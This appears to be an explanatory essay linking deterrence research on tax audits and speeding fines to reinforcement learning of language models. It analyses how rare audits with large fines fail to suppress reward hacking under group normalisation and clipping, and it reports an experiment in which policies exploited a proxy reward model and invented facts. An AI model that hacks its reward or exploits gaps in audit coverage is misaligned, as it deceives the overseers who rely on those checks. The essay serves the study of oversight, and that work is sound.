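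The belief is a mistake if audits are random, since one audit then doesn't change the chance of the next. But an audited person might also evade to win back the money lost to a fine. Psychologists call this loss repair. In *Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies* (2009), Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in an experiment with 120 students. In each of 60 rounds, the students owed tax of 200 on an income of 1,000. They knew that the chance of an audit was 15% and that anyone caught would pay the evaded tax plus a fine of three times that amount.

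Kastlunger and colleagues concluded that misjudging the odds was the main cause and that loss repair played a smaller part. If loss repair were the main cause, fined students should have evaded more afterwards and honest students should have stayed honest. But in the group with randomly timed audits, 53% of the students who had paid in full paid less in the next round, compared with 37% of those caught evading.

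This comparison is flawed because people who paid in full can't pay more after an audit, and people who paid nothing can't pay less. If students tossed a coin in every round to decide between paying in full and paying nothing, half of those who had paid in full would pay less after an audit, even though the audit had no effect. Kasper and Rablen (2023), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, found that this problem could account for the whole drop. When they excluded the observations it could distort, the average effect of an audit in their standard experiment changed from negative to positive.

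Kasper and Rablen nevertheless found direct evidence of the mistaken belief. They reminded participants in every round that the chance of an audit was 10% and paid them for accurate estimates of it, yet estimates still fell after an audit. But Barron and Yechiam found that a lower estimate doesn't always make people take more risks. The cause of the drop in compliance remains in dispute. Mittone (2017), in *The Bomb-Crater Effect of Tax Audits*, reports a further experiment and concludes that the existing explanations are unsatisfactory. A fall in caution soon after a penalty also fits the wavy recency effect, so the timing doesn't settle the cause.

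The drop disappeared when Kasper and Rablen made audits more realistic. In one version, they audited the 10% of participants who reported the least income, so an audited person could learn that others were reporting more and that reporting more would reduce the risk of another audit. Compliance rose after an audit in this version.

### The lasting effect of early audits

The timing of the first audits had a longer-lasting effect. In one of Mittone's experiments, one group faced audits only in the first 30 rounds and the other only in the last 30. The group with early audits paid about 112,000 lire in the first half and 116,000 in the second, when nobody checked them. The other group paid about 88,000 in the first half and only 89,000 in the second, despite the audits. Morreale, Mittone and Casal, in *Social dynamics in tax compliance*, call this the echo effect, in which people form lasting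 habits of honesty or evasion from their first experiences of audits.

Kastlunger and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect. They gave two groups the same pattern of nine audits, beginning with three in a row, but started it at different times. The table shows the average tax paid per round, out of 200.

| Rounds | Audits in rounds 1–20 | Audits in rounds 20–39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 123 | 121 |
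| 11–20 | 144 | 117 |
| 21–30 | 141 | 129 |
| 31–40 | 104 | 125 |
| 41–50 | 82 | 125 |
| 51–60 | 71 | 104 |

Early audits raised payments, but the gain lasted only about ten rounds after the audits stopped. In a second experiment, one extra audit after round 31 kept payments from falling until the last ten rounds.

The students had good reason to pay less as the experiment went on. At the stated audit rate of 15%, the chance of 40 rounds without an audit is about 0.15%, so they could reasonably suspect that the audits had ended. Even at the stated rate, each unit of evaded tax saved 1 with probability 0.85 and cost 3 with probability 0.15, for an average gain of 0.40. The Czech drivers, in contrast, kept passing working cameras.

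### Reported income after a real audit

Outside the laboratory, people usually report more income after an audit. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied more than 53,000 tax returns in a British programme that chose people for audit at random, so differences between audited and unaudited people can't come from the tax office picking likely evaders. People reported more tax for five years after an audit. Only those whose returns contained errors responded, as we would expect if the audit corrected their behaviour. The extra tax reported in later returns made up 60% to 65% of the revenue from auditing.

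The effect also depends on how easily people can hide income. According to *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers*, DeBacker and colleagues found that US audits raised reported self-employment income by 7.5% over three years but raised reported wages by only 0.4%.

However, an audit may change the real risk as well as the taxpayer's estimate of it. Once inspectors have examined someone's finances, they know roughly what that person should report next year. Kasper and Rablen note that Advani and colleagues explain their result this way, and it would explain why the effect lasted longer for stable sources of income. A taxpayer who knew this would report more even if they hadn't underestimated the risk before the audit. The Czech tickets are better evidence of learning because they left the risk and the fines unchanged.

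The effect of an audit also depends on its type and timing. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) compared audited self-employed Americans with similar people who had not been audited. Face-to-face audits raised reported tax by 42% over two years if they began before the person filed the next return, and by 21% if they began later. Audits by post cost less than a tenth as much. Early ones reduced reported tax by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second, while later ones raised it by 26% in the first year.

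Beer and colleagues say that the difference between the weak effect of early postal audits and the effect of later ones remains unexplained. People may not recognise postal audits as audits. In a survey that Beer and colleagues cite, most people who had been through one said they hadn't been audited. But this should have weakened the effect of the later postal audits too.

### How few people meet the penalty

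If one modest fine can change behaviour for two years, rare penalties may deter so little because few people are ever penalised. Only about 4% of the cars in the Czech data got a ticket. These cars passed the cameras more often and accounted for roughly a fifth of all speeding, so cutting their speeding by a third would reduce total speeding by only about 7%.

The same arithmetic is a problem for Becker's cheap solution. Suppose each person commits 20 violations a year, and those who get fined then reduce their violations by a third. If an authority catches one violation in 20, about 64% of people receive at least one fine during the year, and violations end the year about 21% lower. If it catches one in 1,000 and multiplies the fine by 50, only 2% of people receive a fine, and violations fall by less than 1%. Even if the larger fine made everyone who paid it stop completely, violations would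 fall by only 2%. To make up the difference, it would have to influence people who have never paid it, as the higher fines for running red lights may have done.

This calculation leaves out people who respond to the threat alone. Before Ricany had speed cameras, measurements suggested that 30% of cars broke the speed limit. Afterwards, cars that never received a ticket broke it on about 13% of rides. The two figures may not be comparable, but some drivers probably slowed down simply because they saw a camera. Ticketed cars also slowed the traffic behind them.

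Lack of exposure can't explain every case where rare penalties fail to deter people, since Barron and Yechiam's participants had all experienced the loss and still gambled. The Czech drivers may have responded more strongly because their penalty was rare but not random. Any driver far enough over the limit could expect a ticket, so those who received one had much more reason than someone caught by a random inspection to think the same offence would be caught again.

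## A worked example: training a policy with one audit in fifty rollouts

The drivers in Ricany slowed down after one ticket, but nobody could observe how the ticket changed their judgement. For a policy in training, a known formula determines how each fine changes its behaviour, so we can calculate how rare large fines and frequent small ones affect the same policy, and at which step their effects begin to differ.

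Suppose an algorithm samples eight rollouts for each prompt. Four are honest and receive a reward of 0, and the other four are violations and receive 1. An audit catches each violation independently with probability p, and a fine F reduces the reward for a caught violation to 1 − F. Three combinations of fine and probability give the same expected fine of 2 per violation: a fine of 100 on one violation in fifty (p = 0.02), a fine of 10 on one in five (p = 0.2), and a fine of 5 on two in five (p = 0.4). In each case the average reward for a violation is 1 − 2 = −1, so a risk-neutral offender in Becker's model would never commit one.

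The figures in this example are calculations, not results from a trained model. They are first-order, so they describe the direction in which a very small update would move the policy, with the eight rollouts held fixed. They leave out how the policy changes afterwards.

### The average push on violations

With centred advantages, the algorithm only subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. Averaged over audited and unaudited rollouts, each violation earns −1 and each honest rollout earns 0, so the group mean is −0.5 and each violation has an expected advantage of −0.5. The expected advantages of the four violations add up to −2. Dividing by the eight rollouts gives a push of −0.25 on violations, which makes them less likely. Without audits, the same calculation gives +0.25.

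This calculation uses only the expected fine, so the push is −0.25 for all three policies. Plain policy gradient therefore doesn't underweight the rarest fine on average. Li and colleagues use the same quantity to compare audit schemes. They found that its sign usually predicted whether hacking would die out in training, but its size didn't show which scheme would work best.

### How much the fine varies

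The penalty for a single violation has a standard deviation of 14 when the fine is 100 and the audit rate p is 0.02, 4 when they are 10 and 0.2, and about 2.4 when they are 5 and 0.4. In a group with four violations, the chance that the audits catch none of them is (1 − p)^4, which is 92% when p is 0.02, 41% when it is 0.2 and 13% when it is 0.4.

If audits catch X of the four violations, the push from that group is (4 − F·X)/16. At an audit rate of 0.02, audits catch nothing in 92% of groups, and the push is +0.25, the same as it would be without audits. When they catch one violation, the push is −6. The average across all groups, including the rarer ones with multiple catches, is −0.25, but no single group produces a push close to that.

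Averaging over many groups brings the average push closer to its expected value of −0.25. For the rarest audits, the push has a standard deviation of 1.75, so it takes 49 groups to reduce the standard error to 0.25, the size of the expected push. At an audit rate of 0.2, four groups are enough. If an update uses 32 prompts, each with four violations in eight rollouts, the total push is towards violations in 27% of updates at an audit rate of 0.02, but in only about 0.1% at 0.2.

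Noise of this kind can do lasting damage because each update changes the policy that generates the next rollouts. A very large step may also change outputs unrelated to the violation, since all outputs depend on the same weights. In training without normalisation, Wang and colleagues recorded a lowest advantage of −28.7 at an audit rate of 0.02, compared with −7.5 at 0.2. A smaller learning rate limits the damage by averaging over more updates, but it also slows all other learning.

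### The floor under a normalised advantage

Group normalisation also divides each advantage by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which limits how negative a fined rollout's advantage can be.

To derive the floor, let e_i be the difference between rollout i's reward and the group mean, in a group of K rollouts. The differences add up to zero, and by the definition of σ their squares add up to (K − 1)σ². If the fined rollout has a difference of e_i, the other K − 1 differences must add up to −e_i. Their squares have the smallest possible total when they are all equal, and that total is e_i²/(K − 1). Therefore

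(K − 1)σ² ≥ e_i² + e_i²/(K − 1) = e_i² · K/(K − 1).

Rearranging gives |e_i|/σ ≤ (K − 1)/√K, so the normalised advantage can't fall below −(K − 1)/√K, which is −2.47 for eight rollouts. Li and colleagues also prove that the advantage of a single fined rollout approaches this floor as its fine grows, while every other rollout's advantage approaches +1/√K, or +0.35 in a group of eight.

The next table shows the normalised advantages in a group where the audits catch one of the four violations.

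| Fine | Caught violation | Each uncaught violation | Each honest rollout | Push on violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.36 | +0.69 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| 10 | −2.45 | +0.52 | +0.22 | −0.11 |
| 100 | −2.47 | +0.37 | +0.34 | −0.17 |

Making the fine twenty times as large barely lowers the advantage of the caught violation. It mainly makes the advantages of the other seven rollouts nearly equal, because the difference between rewards of 0 and 1 is tiny next to a reward of −99. The three uncaught violations still get slightly higher advantages than the honest rollouts.

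To get the expected push, we also need the groups with no catches or several. With no catch, the normalised push is +0.468. If the fine is 100, it is −0.171 with one catch, −0.266 with two, −0.360 with three and −0.468 with four. At an audit rate of 0.02, the first three cases have probabilities of 0.922, 0.075 and 0.002, and the others are too rare to matter. The expected push is

0.922 × 0.468 − 0.075 × 0.171 − 0.002 × 0.266 ≈ +0.42.

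The same steps for the other policies give the last column of this table. The table also includes training without audits and training with a fine of 2 on every violation.

| Audit rate | Fine | Groups with no catch | Push, centred | Push, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 100% | +0.25 | +0.47 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 92% | −0.25 | +0.42 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 41% | −0.25 | +0.10 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 13% | −0.25 | −0.08 |
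| 1 | 2 | 0% | −0.25 | −0.47 |

Li and colleagues work through a group with the same gain and expected fine but an audit rate of 0.28. Their result of +0.016 falls between the values for audit rates of 0.2 and 0.4, as it should.

With normalisation, fines with the same expected value therefore have very different effects on the policy. At an audit rate of 0.02, the policy moves towards violations almost as strongly as it would with no audits, even though violating loses 1 on average.

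### Why a larger fine doesn't help

Raising the fine, which would be Becker's answer to weak deterrence at a low audit rate, cannot make the expected push negative here. With four violations in a group of eight, the push can be no lower than −0.468, whatever the rewards. Even if every group with a catch produced that push, the average at an audit rate of 0.02 would be 0.922 × 0.468 − 0.078 × 0.468, or about +0.40. Raising the fine from 100 towards infinity lowers the expected push only from +0.418 to +0.417. More generally, Li and colleagues prove that as independent audits become rarer, the normalised push approaches its value without audits, whatever reward a caught violation receives.

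In this example, a large enough fine can reverse the push only if audits catch at least about one violation in four. At an audit rate of 0.2, even an infinite fine leaves the push at +0.07. At 0.4, raising the fine lowers the push from −0.08 towards −0.16.

This resembles small-sample reliance, because a normalised update depends mainly on how often a group contains a caught violation and much less on the size of the fine. The causes differ, however, because a person who relies on small samples ignores most of the record, while the algorithm uses every reward in the group and then removes most of the effect of the fine's size by normalising.

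Larger groups are more likely to contain a caught violation, but a moderate increase in group size doesn't make the push negative. With a fine of 100, an audit rate of 0.02, and half of all rollouts violating, the push is still +0.23 in groups of 64 and +0.02 in groups of 256. In extremely large groups it turns negative but settles at only −0.03, because the fines inflate the standard deviation. A fine of 2 on every violation would produce a push of −0.5 in such groups.

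The result also depends on how common violations are. If only one of the eight rollouts is a violation, its normalised advantage is +2.47 when the audit misses it and −2.47 when the audit catches it, for any fine above 1. Its expected advantage at audit rate p is 2.47 × (1 − 2p), which is negative only if audits catch more than half of all violations. An audit rate of 0.4 therefore discourages violations when half the rollouts violate but encourages a lone violation, so normalised training at that rate might reduce violations without eliminating them. With centred advantages, a lone violation has a negative expected advantage at any audit rate, as long as the expected fine exceeds the gain.

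In real groups, honest rollouts may earn different rewards depending on whether they solve the task, which changes the standard deviation. The floor on a fined rollout's advantage doesn't depend on this variation, but the audit rate at which the push changes sign does.

### Limits on rewards and gradients

Leaving out normalisation removes this floor, but other parts of a training system may still limit a large fine. The simplest case is reward clipping, which replaces any reward outside a chosen range with the nearest allowed value. Suppose the lowest allowed reward is −10. A caught violation with a fine of 100 should receive −99 but receives −10, so its effective fine is 11. At an audit rate of 0.02, the expected fine falls to 0.22, well below the gain of 1, and the centred push becomes +0.20. The fines of 10 and 5 are unaffected because their rewards of −9 and −4 are above the limit.

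If the lowest possible reward is −c and the audit rate is p, the expected fine can exceed the gain of 1 only if p(1 + c) > 1. A limit of −10 therefore requires an audit rate above 1 in 11. The designer can fix this by allowing lower rewards, but a limit that one person added to keep training stable may make someone else's fine too small to deter violations.

Gradient clipping acts later, on the combined update. If the update is larger than a set limit, the algorithm shrinks it to that limit while keeping its direction. We can illustrate this by treating the centred push from one group as the whole update and limiting its size to 1. For the rarest audits, a group without a catch still contributes +0.25, while a group with a catch contributes −1 instead of −6 or less. The average changes from −0.25 to +0.15. With a fine of 10 it changes only to −0.23, and with a fine of 5 it doesn't change.

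This overstates the problem for larger batches. If the algorithm first averages 32 such groups, one catch shifts the average by about 0.2, so a limit of 1 rarely takes effect. In practice the limit applies to the whole gradient, whose size depends on the model and the task. Li and colleagues point out that gradient clipping and adaptive optimisers, which rescale each weight's step according to its recent gradients, break the exact link between the expected fine and the expected change in the weights.

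Proximal policy optimisation instead clips the change in an output's probability since the algorithm sampled it. With the common setting of 0.2, which Li and colleagues used, a fined output stops contributing to the update once its tokens have become 20% less likely. A larger fine can't by itself push their probabilities past that point. The limit matters only when the algorithm updates several times on the same rollouts, since no probability has changed yet on the first update.

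### When a run contains no caught violation

All these calculations assume that audits catch some violations. In both settings that Li and colleagues studied, a run produced 10,240 rollouts over 40 steps, and about a quarter of the rollouts were hacks at the start. If that share stayed constant, a run would contain about 2,560 such violations. Auditing 1 in 50 rollouts would catch about 51 of them. Auditing 1 in 1,000 would catch two or three on average, and none in 8% of runs. Auditing 1 in 10,000 would catch 0.26 on average, and none in 77% of runs.

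At a catch rate of one in 10,000, the fine must be 20,000 for the expected fine to be 2. But in 77% of runs the policy is never caught, so the rewards are identical to those of a run with no fines. No algorithm that learns only from those rewards could respond to the penalty, however it handled rare events. Whenever the expected number of catches in a run is below one, the chance of having none is more than about a third.

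*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related result about training with a verifier, an automatic check that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Without any audits, the record of prompts, answers and verdicts has the same probability distribution whether or not some accepted answers are hacks. This means no monitor can detect hacking from the record, and no method that uses only the record can guarantee to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers. A run whose audits miss every violation is in almost the same position, and the clean audits may even make violations look rarer than they are.

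Auditing only some answers can be enough, however. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits according to a rule, with a verifier that checked only the last two. Ordinary training raised acceptance to 99.4%, but only 2.2% of answers were correct. They then used audits to estimate which change in the weights would make hacks more likely, and adjusted the update in the opposite direction while preserving progress on the verifier's reward. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Hacks made up a large share of the model's output from the start, so even partial audits found many examples. The experiment doesn't show whether one audit in fifty would work. An adapted version of the method also failed to suppress hacking in one of Li and colleagues' settings.

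### Learning from its own rollouts

The chance that an audit catches a violation also depends on how often the policy commits one. In on-policy training, the algorithm learns from rollouts that the current policy has just produced, so a policy that rarely commits violations produces little evidence about them. People who avoid an option after one bad outcome similarly get little new evidence about it, which is why the hot stove effect lasts.

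Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, prove that the effect can arise in a simple algorithm. Their learner tracks the average payoff it has seen from each option. It usually chooses the option with the higher average but sometimes picks at random, and it does so less often over time. One option always pays 0, and the other pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. After a run of bad draws from the risky option, the learner seldom chooses it again, so the low average goes uncorrected. The probability that the learner chooses the safe option eventually approaches one, although both options have the same expected payoff and nobody designed the learner to avoid risk.

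The learner can remove this bias by giving more weight to payoffs from options it was unlikely to choose, or by adding a bonus to the estimate for an option it has seldom tried. Haupt and Narayanan show that both methods can restore indifference between equally good options.

Policy gradient shares part of this problem. Consider a single choice in which the policy violates with probability v. The expected change in its preference for violating is proportional to

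v(1 − v)(1 − pF).

With an expected fine of 2, this is −0.25 when v is one half, the same as the centred push in the example. When v is 0.01, it is about −0.01. Suppose instead that the fine at an audit rate of 0.02 is only 25. The expected fine is then 0.5, so violations increase reward on average. A few early catches could still make violations rare. The policy would then return to them slowly because v(1 − v) is small, and in the meantime it would resemble a person who avoids a hot stove after touching it once.

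But plain policy gradient doesn't store a pessimistic average. At any v between 0 and 1, the expected update still has the right sign, so a bad early experience delays learning without biasing the next update. The delay is also symmetrical, since a policy that violates 99% of the time changes as slowly as one that violates 1% of the time. The hot stove effect, by contrast, slows learning only about options the learner avoids. If all eight rollouts in a group violate, their advantages sum to zero whatever the fines, and there is no honest rollout to reinforce.

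### Making the rare penalty more common

A designer who controls the training environment can make rare penalties more common there and reduce their weight to compensate. This is called importance sampling. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (2008), Frank, Mannor and Precup applied it to failures such as a broken network link. They assumed a simulator in which they could change only how often a failure occurs. If the real probability is ε and the simulated one is ε′, each failure gets a weight of ε/ε′ and each ordinary step gets a weight of (1 − ε)/(1 − ε′). With these weights, the average matches the one at the real probability. The algorithm adjusts ε′ as it learns, so that failures with a larger effect on long-run reward occur more often.

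Frank and colleagues ran one test in small random environments with a rare event of probability 0.001. An ordinary learner needs about 2,300 steps for a 90% chance of encountering the event at least once. They gave the ordinary method 2,300 steps for each step of their own, and it still produced worse estimates. In a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, each link failed about once every four years. Their algorithm learned to simulate a failure on each link about every 54 days and reached a stable estimate much sooner than the ordinary method.

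To apply importance sampling to the fines, suppose the designer raises the audit rate from 0.02 to 0.2. Each catch then gets a weight of 0.02/0.2, or one tenth, so the fine of 100 counts as 10. This is the second policy in the example. Importance sampling replaces a rare large fine with a more frequent small one, but it takes ten times as many audits. Frank and colleagues could create failures without extra work, while an auditor has to check real outputs to find violations. The method therefore suits a simulated environment where checks take little effort, with labor-intensive audits only after deployment.

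Frank and colleagues used their method to evaluate a fixed policy. In *FIRE*, Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended it to learn a policy for where to keep backup copies of a mobile user's data in case a nearby server fails. They trained the policy in a simulator with extra failures, weighted the updates to correct for those extra failures, and then used the policy at the natural failure rate. Unlike a policy trained the standard way, it learned to prepare for failures, which reduced costs when they occurred.

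Some failures depend on a whole sequence of events, so raising a single probability isn't enough. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that learn to steer each simulation towards failure from its current state, then weight the results to correct for the steering. An auditor could similarly check suspicious outputs more often. To keep the expected fine at 2, the auditor would fine a violation 4 if it had a 1 in 2 chance of being audited, and 400 if it had a 1 in 200 chance. Targeting audits this way would reduce the noise from obvious violations but increase it for violations that look innocent, and group normalisation would cap the largest fines.

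Becker's bargain is a form of importance weighting. If an auditor checks one violation in fifty and multiplies the fine of 2 by fifty, the penalty is an unbiased estimate of a fine of 2 on every violation. Normalisation makes the estimate biased because it rescales the fine after the multiplication. Li and colleagues describe a correction by Sakib and colleagues that normalises first. It calculates the normalised advantages with and without a full audit of the group, then divides the difference by the audit probability.

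The auditor would check a whole group with probability 0.02 and impose a fine of 2 on each violation found. A full audit changes the push from +0.468 to −0.468, a difference of 0.936. Multiplying this difference by fifty to correct for the rarity of audits gives an audited group a push of about −46, while the other 98% of groups keep a push of +0.468. The average push is −0.468, as under a full audit. The correction therefore removes the cap but brings back extreme noise. In one of Li and colleagues' two settings, such designs suppressed hacking but produced less accurate models than a less noisy design with the same audit budget.

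Replaying old fines requires no extra audits. Prioritised experience replay stores past events and reuses surprising ones more often. Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Zipfian Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, considered it as a remedy for agents that fail in rare situations. One agent had to respond to 50 objects, some far more common than others. It looked almost perfect in normal training conditions, but responded correctly to the ten rarest objects less than 60% of the time. Chan and colleagues found that changes to the learning objective, memory or additional training tasks could each moderately improve performance.

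A rare situation differs from a rare fine, because an agent may get reliable feedback on an unusual object, while a fine can follow a common violation by chance. Replaying a fined output would make the fine count too much unless the algorithm also reduced its weight. The current policy may also no longer produce an old fined output, and replay can't supply a fine that never occurred.

### Predicting the fine

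A second model could remove the randomness by learning the average fine for each kind of output. The algorithm would then fine every violation that predicted average, whether or not an audit caught it, so the policy would face frequent small fines even though audits remained rare. If the predictions were right, every violation in the example would be fined 2, and the push would be −0.25 with centred advantages and −0.47 with normalisation.

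The model would still have to learn from noisy fines. Estimating the average fine with a standard error of 0.5 takes 784 violations when a fine of 100 comes one time in fifty, but only 24 when a fine of 5 comes two times in five. The model still has an advantage over ordinary policy gradient because it can combine evidence from many updates, while each policy gradient update relies only on its own rollouts. If the designer already knows the audit rate, the model has the easier task of predicting only whether an output is a violation, and it can also learn from audits that find no violation.

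The method of prediction may also matter. Quantities related to rare events can be estimated directly, by averaging final outcomes. Temporal-difference learning instead updates each prediction using the prediction made one step later, so it can learn from sequences that never reach the rare event. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* shows that, in systems with a finite number of states, a version of this method can achieve the same relative accuracy as direct averaging far more efficiently. This could help when a violation develops over many steps, some of which make a fine more likely. It wouldn't help with the single random audit in the example, which has no intermediate step to learn from.

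Predicted fines, unlike random ones, depend on a model trained on earlier outputs, so they can become less accurate as the policy changes. If the policy finds a violation that the model wrongly predicts to be harmless, the algorithm applies no fine and makes the violation more common. The designer would still need random audits to find such errors and would have to retrain the model often enough to correct them.

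## Training against a reward model with equal expected fines

Calculating one update doesn't show how a policy will behave after hundreds of them, because each update changes the outputs that are later audited. In an experiment from October 2026, Wang and colleagues trained the same language model under audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20%. They set lower fines for higher audit rates to keep the expected fine the same, then compared the final policies.

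### The proxy and the gold reward

The policy was a 1.7-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3. It had already learned, by imitating example conversations, to answer requests. Its reward in the experiment came from the proxy, a reward model built on the same base model. The proxy had learned from 3,000 pairs of answers, each marked with the better one, and picked the better answer in about 80% of new pairs. The gold reward, which stands in for true quality, was the average score from two reward models with 8 billion parameters each.

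Wang and colleagues put both rewards on a common scale, measured in standard deviations. The amount by which the proxy overrates an answer is

ρ = z_p − z_g,

where z_p is the proxy reward and z_g is the gold reward. They call this difference rent, the economists' term for income that a firm gains by influencing its regulator without producing anything of value. Rent above a certain tolerance is the violation in this experiment.

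Some of this rent came from invented facts. Wang and colleagues asked policies about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. The starting model made up details for 83% of them, and the model trained against this proxy without audits did so for 97%. The proxy gave confident details a higher score than an admission of uncertainty. Removing formatting from the trained policy's answers eliminated 35% of the rent that training had added.

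Over 600 training steps without audits, the proxy reward rose steadily while the gold reward levelled off. Wang and colleagues measure the gap with a capture index,

1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward).

An index of 0 means true quality rose as much as the proxy reward, and an index of 1 means it didn't rise at all. Without audits, the index reached 0.41, so about two-fifths of the apparent improvement was rent.

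### Three audit policies on one line

An audited rollout receives the gold reward instead of the proxy reward and is fined F for each unit of rent above the tolerance τ. Wang and colleagues set τ so that 90% of the starting model's answers had rent below it. At the start of training, about one audit in ten therefore led to a fine. The product of F and the audit rate p was 1 in all three conditions.

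Each training step used 512 rollouts, eight for each of 64 prompts. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these figures, assuming that one audit in ten leads to a fine.

| Audit rate | F | Audits per step | Fines per step | Steps without a fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 10 | 1 | 36% |
| 5% | 20 | 26 | 3 | 8% |
| 20% | 5 | 102 | 10 | almost none |

Even at the lowest audit rate, a full run included about 6,100 audits, which would produce about 600 fines if the policy kept committing violations at its starting rate. If rare fines worked less well here, it wasn't because the policy never encountered them.

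### Effects on quality and rent

Audits use the gold reward during training, so Wang and colleagues needed a separate measure of quality. Two judge models from a different family compared each trained policy's answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts. The judge win rate is the share of prompts on which the judges preferred the trained policy. The table shows averages over three runs, except for the last row, which averages two.

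| Training condition | Judge win rate | Capture index | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0.666 | 0.41 | 1.67 |
| 2% audited, F = 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 | 1.72 |
| 5% audited, F = 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 | 1.71 |
| 20% audited, F = 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 | 1.90 |
| 5% audited, no fines | 0.680 | 0.37 | 1.73 |
| Gold reward for every rollout | 0.757 | −0.26 | 2.24 |

With the expected fine held equal, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.065). This result favours certainty over severity, because Wang and colleagues had decided in advance that an interval entirely above zero would do so. They would have treated an interval entirely between −0.03 and 0.03 as consistent with Becker's model.

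Using the gold reward for every rollout raised the win rate by 0.091 over training without audits. Rare, severe audits achieved about 7% of that gain, and the most frequent audits achieved about half.

However, the win rate rose mostly between audit rates of 2% and 5%, by 0.037. It rose by only 0.005 between 5% and 20%, although the number of audits quadrupled. The three runs at 5% also differed much more from one another than the runs at the other two rates did, so more runs might show the improvement at a different point.

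### Did the rare fines deter less?

Wang and colleagues conclude that certainty deters better than severity, but the judge win rate measures answer quality, not the rent that the fines were meant to reduce. Rare fines did reduce rent. At an audit rate of 2%, the capture index fell from 0.41 to 0.20, about the same as at 5%. Audits without fines lowered it only to 0.37, even at 5%, so the fines must have caused most of the drop at 2%.

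A learner that ignored rare penalties would have kept collecting rent. This policy responded to the fine by exploiting the proxy less, but its answers barely improved in the judges' view. One reason is that the capture index can fall either because the gold reward rises more or because the proxy reward rises less. The starting model's gold reward was about 0.5, and rare audits raised the final value only from 1.67 to 1.72, so the published figures imply that the gain in proxy reward shrank from about 2.0 standard deviations to about 1.6.

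The capture index and the gold reward were almost identical at audit rates of 2% and 5%, and only the judges' win rate was clearly higher at 5%. At 20%, rent was lower and both measures of quality were higher than at 2%. The 20% runs are the best evidence for frequent audits, but they also received ten times as many gold scores as the 2% runs.

### The gold reward in every audit

An audit affects training even when it doesn't lead to a fine, because it replaces the proxy reward with a better one. Averaged over audited and unaudited rollouts, an answer earns

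z_g + (1 − p) · ρ − pF · max(0, ρ − τ).

Since pF = 1 in this experiment, an extra unit of rent raises the expected reward by 1 − p when rent is below the tolerance and lowers it by p when rent is above. Above the tolerance, an extra unit lowers the expected reward by only 0.02 at an audit rate of 2%, compared with 0.20 at 20%. The expected fine exactly cancels the gain from the extra rent, so the expected reward falls only because audits also replace the proxy score.

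The three conditions are therefore not quite economically equivalent. In all three, a risk-neutral policy would do best to raise its rent to the tolerance and stop, but the incentive to lower rent after exceeding the tolerance is ten times as strong at a 20% audit rate as at 2%. Frequent audits also reduce the reward for each unit of rent below the tolerance, from 0.98 at 2% to 0.80 at 20%. Becker's model would predict some advantage for frequent audits even if the policy weighted every fine correctly.

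Wang and colleagues ran the condition without fines to check how much the additional gold reward mattered. At an audit rate of 5%, the additional reward raised the win rate by 0.014, while audits with fines raised it by 0.043. They infer that deterrence accounts for most of the effect. That's a reasonable reading of the 5% runs, but they didn't run the same check at 2% or 20%.

If the gain from gold scores grew in proportion to the audit rate, auditing 20% of rollouts without fines would raise the win rate by 0.056, to 0.722, which is higher than the 0.714 that Wang and colleagues observed with fines. The true figure for 20% is probably lower, because using the gold reward for every rollout adds only 0.091, so the gain can't stay proportional all the way to 100%. But the available results don't rule out that better rewards, rather than more certain fines, produced most of the advantage at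 20%.

Runs without fines at all three audit rates would show how much of the slope comes from the gold reward. Alternatively, audited rollouts could keep their proxy reward, minus the fine. The expected reward for each answer would then be the same at every audit rate, as Becker's comparison requires.

### What large fines did to the updates

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. The lowest advantage was −28.7 at an audit rate of 2% and −1.3 without audits. The training method compares each rollout with the average of the other seven for the same prompt. It doesn't divide by their standard deviation, so the floor on normalised advantages can't explain the weak effect of rare fines.

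Noise could explain why the policy collected less rent without giving much better answers. The algorithm applies one advantage to a whole answer, so a large fine makes every word in it less likely, including the good parts. Those good parts should also appear in answers that escape a fine, so the errors should average out over many fined answers. At first there was about one fine per step, which is too few for this to happen quickly.

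An experiment by Bereket and Leskovec (2025) supports the view that this training method doesn't systematically discount unlikely outcomes. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, they trained models to state the probability of an event and rewarded them according to whether it happened. On simulated data, models trained with the method that Wang and colleagues used were off by 0.002 on average. With group normalisation the average error was 0.239, because the models came to give the lowest available probability to events whose true probability was below one half and the highest to the rest.

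The result also held for a language model with 4 billion parameters that predicted the outcomes of gene experiments. Its average error was 0.04 without normalisation and 0.29 with it. These tasks didn't focus on events as rare as a fine in the 2% runs, but the results make it less likely that the method itself is biased against rare outcomes.

Gradient clipping may still have weakened the largest fines. Wang and colleagues used the training library verl, which limits the size of the gradient to 1.0 by default, according to its *Config Explanation*. They don't list this limit among their settings. If they left it at the default, clipping may have shrunk steps with a very large fine more than others, which would have made the rare fine less severe in practice.

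Larger batches would help separate these explanations. If every update used ten times as many prompts, noise and clipping should harm the 2% runs less, and their win rate should move closer to that of the 20% runs. The difference in the share of gold scores would remain, so any gap it causes should persist.

### The return on each audit

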